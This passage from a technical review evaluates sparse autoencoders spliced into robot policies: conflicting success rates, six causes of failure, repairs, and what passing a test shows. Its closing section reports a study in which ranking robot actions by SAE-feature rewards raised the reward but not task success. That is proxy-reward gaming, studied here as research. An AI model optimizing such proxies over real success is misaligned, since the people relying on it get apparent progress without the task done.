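Unused features don't explain the failure either. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, only 3.1% of the SAE's 32,768 features ever fired. That is about 1,000 features, too few to express every direction in an activation with 4,096 numbers. But at layer 0, 94.1% of the features fired and the policy still failed every time. At layer 5 of π0.5's action-producing part, only about 150 features ever fired for an activation with 1,024 numbers, yet success stayed at 95.8%.

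*Line of Sight* (2025) found a similar failure in a model that answers questions about images and doesn't control a robot. Replacing the activations at all the image tokens with SAE reconstructions lowered its accuracy only slightly. Replacing them at every token, including the text, lowered accuracy to near chance and made the answers incoherent, even though the SAEs had a fairly good loss-recovered score. The paper suggests that the SAEs had been trained mostly on image captions and simple instructions, and that the multiple-choice questions were too different from these. This model also produces its output one token at a time, so feeding tokens back in could have contributed to the failure. The result is still a reason to test image, instruction and action tokens separately in OpenVLA.

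Two changes to how OpenVLA produces its output would test the explanation more directly, without retraining the model. The first is to compute each movement as the average of all the bins, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely bin. If the arm still freezes, sudden jumps between bins are not the main problem. The second is to use the spliced network for only one of the seven tokens at a time, with the intact network choosing all the earlier ones. If each token is accurate when tested this way but the action is inaccurate when the spliced network chooses all seven, the errors probably come from feeding its choices back in.

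### Results that conflict

Grant and colleagues report two success rates for OpenVLA-OFT with SAEs that are hard to reconcile. They give 99.2% when comparing it with the original OpenVLA, but their full results average 80.1%, and no suite averages more than 86.6%. The higher figure may come from one good layer, or it may be a misplaced baseline, since it exactly matches the intact policy's success rate on the Object suite. The 80.1% average is the better figure to cite because it covers all 32 layers and all four suites.

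A more serious conflict concerns averaged SAEs and how the hook writes their output. The main results for averaged SAEs use replacement, according to the paper, and give 80.4% for X-VLA and 82.6% for GR00T. In a separate comparison, also with averaged SAEs, replacement almost always fails and residual write-back usually succeeds:

| Policy | Replacement | Residual write-back | Average in the main results |
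| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.0% | 73.3% | 7.3% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 2.0% | 82.0% | 82.6% |
| X-VLA | 3.3% | 100.0% | 80.4% |

Each figure in the separate comparison comes from a single experimental setting. If a setting is one layer on one suite, X-VLA's average covers 96 settings, so one failure would barely change it. In that case, the settings in the comparison were very unusual for both X-VLA and GR00T, and the improvement would be weak evidence about these policies in general.

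Alternatively, the main results for these two policies may come from residual write-back. The paper's introduction suggests this, since according to it X-VLA and GR00T allow averaging "as long as the reconstruction is written back as a residual". Until someone reruns these tests, it is unclear whether either policy works with averaged activations under replacement.

It's also unclear what residual write-back means here. The paper's formula for editing features, given earlier, leaves the activation unchanged when there is no edit. If that formula was used, the 100.0% for X-VLA is not evidence about the SAE. But Grant and colleagues also write that per-token results would be the same with either method. That can't be right under their formula, because X-VLA's per-token success rate would rise from 50.6% to the original 95.2%.

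A different formula would make the statement true. Write h_i for the activation at token i, h̄ for the average over tokens and D(z̄) for the SAE's reconstruction of that average. The hook could write

h_i + D(z̄) − h̄

This replaces the average but keeps each token's difference from it. If there is no averaging, h̄ is h_i, and the hook writes the plain reconstruction, as in replacement. This reading of the code is a guess. If it is right, the high success rates show that the SAE rebuilds the average well enough for the policy to work, but not that the policy can run on the SAE's output alone, because the differences between tokens don't pass through the SAE.

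### Better results for π0.5

Jin and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded at almost the same rate when it ran on reconstructions. At four layers of its action-producing part, the policy with spliced-in reconstructions succeeded in 95.8–97.2% of episodes, compared with 96.4% for the intact policy. Each spliced figure comes from 400 episodes. At four layers of PaliGemma, the spliced policy succeeded in 95.8–97.8% of episodes, compared with 96.8% for the intact policy.

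These high scores are convincing in the action-producing part because the policy clearly depends on the activations there. Switching off a single highly ranked feature reduced success to between 0% and about 15%, depending on the layer and how the team ranked the features. The result at PaliGemma's layer 16 is much weaker evidence, since switching off 16 random features there had almost no effect.

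It isn't clear why Grant and colleagues measured a loss of 8.6 points on the same policy. Both teams used an average of 64 active features per token. Layer choice doesn't fully explain the gap, because both tested layers 5 and 11. Grant's team got the worse result with a larger dictionary, which had eight times as many features as inputs in these tests, while Jin's had equal numbers.

The training methods may matter more. Jin's team used BatchTopK, which limits the total number of active features across a batch of tokens, so a difficult token can use more than 64 features if an easy one uses fewer. Their encoder and decoder also had separate weights, while Grant's team used the same weights for both. Training both designs on the same activations and testing them from the same starting states would show whether either choice explains the difference. For now, tolerance to splicing should not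 be treated as a fixed property of π0.5, because it also depends on the SAE.

### Tests that read or edit features

Swann and colleagues used SAEs to examine π0.5 and OpenVLA but didn't report success rates with reconstructions spliced in. They judged a random sample of 120 features by eye and found 95 interpretable. They also tested features by adding their directions to π0.5's original activations. One feature normally fires when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp. When they strengthened it, the robot hovered over the object without picking it up. Strengthening another feature, which normally fires while the robot carries something, made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination.

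These experiments are good evidence that the directions affect behaviour. They don't show how much the SAE leaves out, because the rest of the original activation stays in place.

Ahmed and colleagues use SAE features to detect when a robot is about to fail. The policy runs on its own activations while a separate monitor reads the features. On π0.5, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.991, meaning it would score a failing case higher than a successful one 99.1% of the time. A monitor that read the full activations had an AUROC of 0.988 and raised twice as many false alarms. The features therefore contain about as much information about failure as the activations, but predicting failure takes much less information than controlling an arm.

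Even for predicting failure, some SAEs lose useful information. Jin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict success from OpenVLA's activations, averaged over each episode. On the Spatial suite, balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight, was 97.6% with the original activations and 79.4% with the SAE's features. On the Object suite, the gap was only 1.6 percentage points.

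A robot can move differently without any change in its success rate. When Jin and colleagues made one π0.5 feature 1.5 times as strong, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average and still succeeded in all 30 episodes. A plain reconstruction could also change the robot's movements without lowering its success rate. A tester can check for this without running extra episodes by comparing the arm's path, maximum height and time to finish in the original and spliced runs.

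## Finding out why a dictionary fails, and what a pass shows

An agent might succeed in 90% of episodes with its own activations but only 40% with an SAE's reconstructions. A poor dictionary could cause this drop, but so could a bug in the hook or a policy that fails with even small errors. These causes produce different patterns in action agreement, KL divergence, value error and return, so a tester who measures all four can often narrow down the cause before training a new SAE.

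### Six causes and how to confirm them

It makes sense to check the causes in the order below, because the first checks take the least work and a fault in the hook would make all later results meaningless.

| Cause | Agreement, KL and value error on recorded states | Return | Experiment that confirms it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hook fault | All bad in nearly every state, or all exactly perfect | Near the floor, or unchanged | Write back an exact copy, then zeros |
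| Too few active features | All somewhat worse, in every phase of the episode | Falls on most levels | Train SAEs with more active features |
| Lost position information | Large action errors, with planned movements too alike; value error may be small | Near the floor | Write the true average at every position, without an SAE |
| Rare but decisive states | Good averages, but very large KL or lost value in a few states | Falls on some levels | Switch the hook off in those states only |
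| States outside the training data | Good even in the worst states | Falls | Measure the errors in states the spliced policy visits |
| Sensitive action head | Small KL and value error, but many changed actions | Falls | Add other errors of the same size |

Computing the NMSE inside the hook, from the vector it receives and the vector it writes, quickly detects many hook faults. If the SAE's NMSE was 0.02 in training but is 0.9 in the hook, the splicing code is probably wrong. This measurement also reveals lost position information, as with the averaged SAEs for π0.5. If the policy also fails when it runs on the true average, a better dictionary of averages won't help.

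Training SAEs with more active features takes time, so it's worth shrinking the error artificially first. With e as the reconstruction error, the hook writes

h − s e

where s = 1 is the ordinary splice and s = 0 is the original activation. Setting s to 0.5 cuts the NMSE to a quarter. If the agent then succeeds as often as before, an SAE with a quarter of the error would probably be good enough, provided its errors point in similar directions. If the agent still fails at s = 0.1, a few more features are unlikely to save it.

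To check whether failures come from rare but decisive states, the tester can run both networks on every observation and use the original network's action whenever the KL divergence between their action distributions exceeds a threshold. Suppose this happens on 2% of steps and raises success from 40% to 87%, while using the original network's action on a random 2% of steps raises it only to 42%. Then a small number of bad decisions accounts for most of the drop in success.

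This problem often occurs with unfamiliar states, since one wrong action can put the agent in a state it has never seen. Switching the hook off after the first disagreement helps separate the two. If the success rate then returns almost to normal, the agent could recover from the first mistake, and later errors caused most of the failures.

A bound for language models suggests another way to detect unfamiliar states. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, collect the pool of all features that fire on a calibration set, and prove that

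R(original) ≤ R(pool) + ε + Δη

R(original) is the intact model's expected loss, and R(pool) is its loss when the spliced-in SAE can use only features from the pool. ε is the average change in loss caused by the full SAE, Δ is the largest possible change, and η is the probability that a new input needs a feature outside the pool.

A tester can estimate η for an agent by building the pool from the original agent's episodes, then counting how often the spliced policy's states activate features outside the pool. A high count suggests unfamiliar states, but a low count doesn't rule them out, because a dictionary with no feature for dead ends can't activate one. The tester should therefore also measure reconstruction error. The bound doesn't cover a closed-loop test, because it assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the evaluation data, and a spliced policy changes the distribution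 of inputs.

To test for a sensitive action head, the tester can replace the SAE's error with a rescaled difference between two real activations, as described earlier. If the policy fails just as often, it probably can't tolerate errors of this size, whichever dictionary makes them. If it fails much less often, the SAE is losing something the policy needs. Dividing the change in the action by the size of the reconstruction error shows how much the later layers amplify errors. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found less amplification in the later layers of the language model Llama-3-8B, but depth made much less difference in GPT-2. Moving the splice to a later layer may therefore help, though it makes the test easier to pass.

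### Repairs and their costs

When errors are spread over all states, the simplest repair is to allow more active features. This removed most of the loss in π0.5, but it makes each explanation longer. A larger dictionary with the same number of active features avoids this but may not help. When Braun and colleagues increased the dictionary from 60 to 100 times the width of a GPT-2 layer, their ordinary SAEs didn't noticeably improve.

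To keep position information, the SAE has to encode each position separately. Ahmed and colleagues use one dictionary for all positions, and train a second SAE if the policy has a separate action-producing part. Most of the vectors at each step come from patches of the camera image, so the dictionary has to be several times wider than the activation to leave features for the instruction and the action. Encoding every position this way takes more storage and computation than averaging.

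If rare states cause the failure, the training data should include more of them. The SAEs that Grant and colleagues trained only on successful episodes, for instance, had no training data from π0.5's activations when an attempt was going wrong. A tester can add failed episodes, change the objects' starting positions, or force a few random actions and then let the original policy recover.

Adding a few such episodes may not be enough. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, some of which fired thousands of times as often as others. All four SAE designs they tried explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If the maze agent enters a dead end on one step in 10,000, the SAE's training data may need to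 include those steps far more often than they naturally occur. This leaves less capacity for ordinary steps, so the tester should check that the error on ordinary steps hasn't grown.

The most direct way to fix failures caused by unfamiliar states is to train the SAE on activations from the spliced policy's own episodes. Ross and colleagues proposed a similar method for imitation learning, in which an expert labels the states the learner reaches. Here the method needs no extra labeling if the network has no memory and only one spliced layer, because the hook already receives the correct activations. The tester adds these activations to the original data, retrains the SAE, and repeats, because the improved policy may reach new states. Each round requires new episodes, which is a serious drawback on a physical robot. The final test also needs starting states that no round has used.

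### Training on behaviour

Squared error treats all directions in the activation equally, even with more data. Another repair is to add a term to the loss that measures what the agent does.

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* uses such a term. The agent plays the Game of Hidden Rules, in which one of two rules assigns each of four shapes to a bucket. The rules disagree about every shape, so the agent can try one and switch if the game rejects its move. The SAE trains on activations saved while the agent plays, with the loss

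‖D(z) − h‖² + β‖z‖₁ + 0.1 ‖G(z) − y‖²

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total strength of the active features. In the third, y holds the agent's action logits, and G is a new linear layer that predicts them from the features.

How much the third term matters depends on the sizes of the logits and activations as well as on its weight of 0.1. If the squared error is typically 20 for the logits and 1 for the activations, this action term counts twice as much as reconstruction. It also penalises adding the same constant to every logit, even though that wouldn't change the policy.

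The third term doesn't contain the decoder D, so it doesn't directly train the decoder to write information about the action in a form the agent's later layers can use. The study uses the SAE only to analyse saved activations, so we don't know whether the SAE would pass a splicing test.

End-to-end training avoids the problem by passing the reconstruction through the network's later layers and minimising the KL divergence between the original and spliced outputs. Braun and colleagues trained SAEs this way on GPT-2. For the same number of active features, these SAEs raised the model's loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did, but they took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

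Much of the benefit may need only a short period of this training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, first trains SAEs on squared error alone, then uses a combined loss for the last 25 million tokens:

½ (MSE + α KL), with α = MSE / KL

Recalculating α for every batch makes the two terms equal in size. This step removed 20–50% of the extra next-token loss caused by splicing. It usually matched or beat full end-to-end training and took about half as long, but it did worse with only 20 active features. Even a very small adjustment to the SAE's weights gave more than half the benefit, and combining different corrections added little. Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAEs share an error that is easy to correct.

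After this fine-tuning, some feature-quality scores improved, especially for SAEs with a strength penalty, but scores for spurious correlation removal (SCR) fell. SCR measures how well switching off features removes a bias from a classifier. The drop is weak evidence of harm, because Chanin found that on artificial data with known features, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

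A more recent method protects information that the output may not use. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) adds a penalty when linear classifiers fitted to the reconstructions make different predictions from ones fitted to the original activations. On GPT-2, this reduced the mismatch by 10.6–11.4% with no increase in reconstruction error, but made each training step about 21% slower. The average KL divergence on ordinary text was no worse than with standard SAEs, within a preset margin, yet the model did worse at working out which of two people a sentence should name next. A good average KL therefore doesn't rule out damage to one skill or a wrong turn at a decision square.

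For the maze agent, the tester could add KL(π ‖ π̂) to the reconstruction error and give decision squares more weight. This would take little computation because the network is small. For π0.5, backpropagating through all ten refinement passes would take much more. Comparing the predicted changes to the plan at one randomly chosen pass would take less computation than that. The dictionary would still need a closed-loop test in either case, because the training uses recorded states.

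### When the dictionary computes the action itself

If an SAE is trained on the same measure used to test it, we may learn little about the layer from a good score. Suppose a tester splices an SAE into the maze network just before the linear layer that scores the five actions. Five features and k = 1 could be enough for a perfect result. Each encoder score would copy one action's logit, TopK would keep the largest, and the decoder would output a vector that gives the same action the highest logit. A greedy agent would then choose the same action as it would with the original network in every state, and earn its full return. But the dictionary would capture walls, cheese and the mouse's position only insofar as they affect the next move.

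Braun and colleagues reply that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for performance directly. This defence is fair if the aim is to explain outputs, but less convincing if the aim is to find out what a layer represents, because in their own experiments SAEs trained only on KL learned quite different features from different random seeds. This suggests that many dictionaries can produce the same outputs. With an added penalty on errors in later layers, SAEs from different seeds learned similar features again.

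The danger is greatest near the output. An SAE's encoder is a single matrix followed by a selection step, so it can't easily compute the action at an early layer if the network needs many more layers to do so. In the Game of Hidden Rules, the SAE takes its input from the positions where the agent makes its decisions, and the action may already be easy to decode there.

The study's feature scores are consistent with this concern. For each bucket, the researchers selected features that were right at least 80% of the time when they fired. At least one of these fired every time the agent chose that bucket, compared with 78.5% for shapes. But the bucket is part of the action that the third loss term trains the features to predict. Without a comparison to an SAE trained without that term, it's unclear how much of the result comes from the agent's representation rather than the training. Perfect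 coverage is also easier to reach with a group of features than with one. When at least one feature in a bucket's group fired, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3% of the time.

Several checks can detect a dictionary that mainly computes the action:

- Measure an output that training didn't use. If the loss included only the action probabilities, the value estimate is a good choice. In the five-feature example, it would probably be badly wrong.
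- Report the reconstruction error at the spliced layer and at each later layer.
- Train several SAEs from different seeds and compare their features.
- Train the fixed-decoder control on the same behavioural loss.
- Test on levels that change the relation between features and actions, such as mazes with the cheese in a new region.

### What a pass shows

An identity map, which copies each activation exactly, would score perfectly on every splicing test, so high fidelity is evidence for an SAE only at a stated sparsity. The most useful way to report results is to plot return and KL for several numbers of active features. Sparsity isn't enough by itself either, as the five-feature example shows.

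A pass at low sparsity, with good reconstruction and a good value estimate, shows that a few active features carry the information the policy needs in the states tested. It doesn't show that the network itself uses these features. Korznikov and colleagues spliced their random baselines into language models and measured KL divergence and next-token loss. SAEs whose decoder directions stayed close to random ones did about as well as fully trained SAEs of an older design, and sometimes better. Even SAEs with fixed random directions did only modestly worse than the trained SAEs.

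The baselines also did well on tests meant to measure feature quality. In one test, a language model described each feature and another used the description to predict when the feature fires. The best baseline scored 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90. The paper's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. Across 30 comparisons, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance every time, and were significantly better at picking out concepts in 21 and at editing in 20. With fixed random directions, explained variance was at most about 0.58, compared with 0.85 after full training. Learning the directions improves reconstruction, but high scores on the usual tests are poor evidence that the directions are meaningful.

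Many separate tests of feature quality are too unreliable to settle the question. Chanin trained four similar variants of one SAE design, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish the variants with confidence, and four of those were reconstruction measures. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed. Scores can also reach their maximum too early. On artificial data, classifiers using 16 features detected known features with over 99% accuracy for almost every SAE, although the SAEs varied widely in how closely their directions matched the true ones.

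A splicing test should get the same kind of audit. The tester can repeat it on the same SAE with new episodes, check that the score generally improves as the SAE trains, and see whether SAEs from different seeds rank in the same order. If the return score changes by five points between repeats, the test can't show that one SAE is two points better than another.

A claim about a particular feature needs an experiment on that feature. If a researcher says that the mouse uses one feature to locate the cheese, changing that feature should redirect the mouse more than changing other features does. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* proposes such comparisons, with randomly chosen features as controls and confidence intervals for the effects, and applies them to a small network that forecasts financial volatility.

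### Raising features linked to success

A feature that reliably accompanies success may still be a bad target to optimize. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, from an ICML 2026 workshop, used SAE features from the robot policy Octo-Base as a reward. The features reflected the task and its phase, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. Without retraining the policy, the researchers generated several candidate movement sequences at each decision and chose the one with the highest reward.

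This raised the reward well above that of randomly chosen sequences, but the robot succeeded in only one of four simulated episodes. Choosing sequences at random and choosing them by the reward from random features also gave one success in four each. The unmodified policy succeeded in all four, and the researchers' sampling code without any ranking succeeded in three.

Four episodes are too few to show that the SAE reward did harm or to rule out a moderate benefit. The unmodified policy also had a perfect score, so the reward couldn't have improved on it. The experiment does show that a large increase in the reward doesn't guarantee success. One possible reason is that the features respond to signs that a task is going well, such as a gripper close to an object, which the robot can produce without finishing the task. A splicing test wouldn't detect this problem, because it keeps the features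 at the levels the encoder computes, whereas the ranking procedure selects actions that push them higher.
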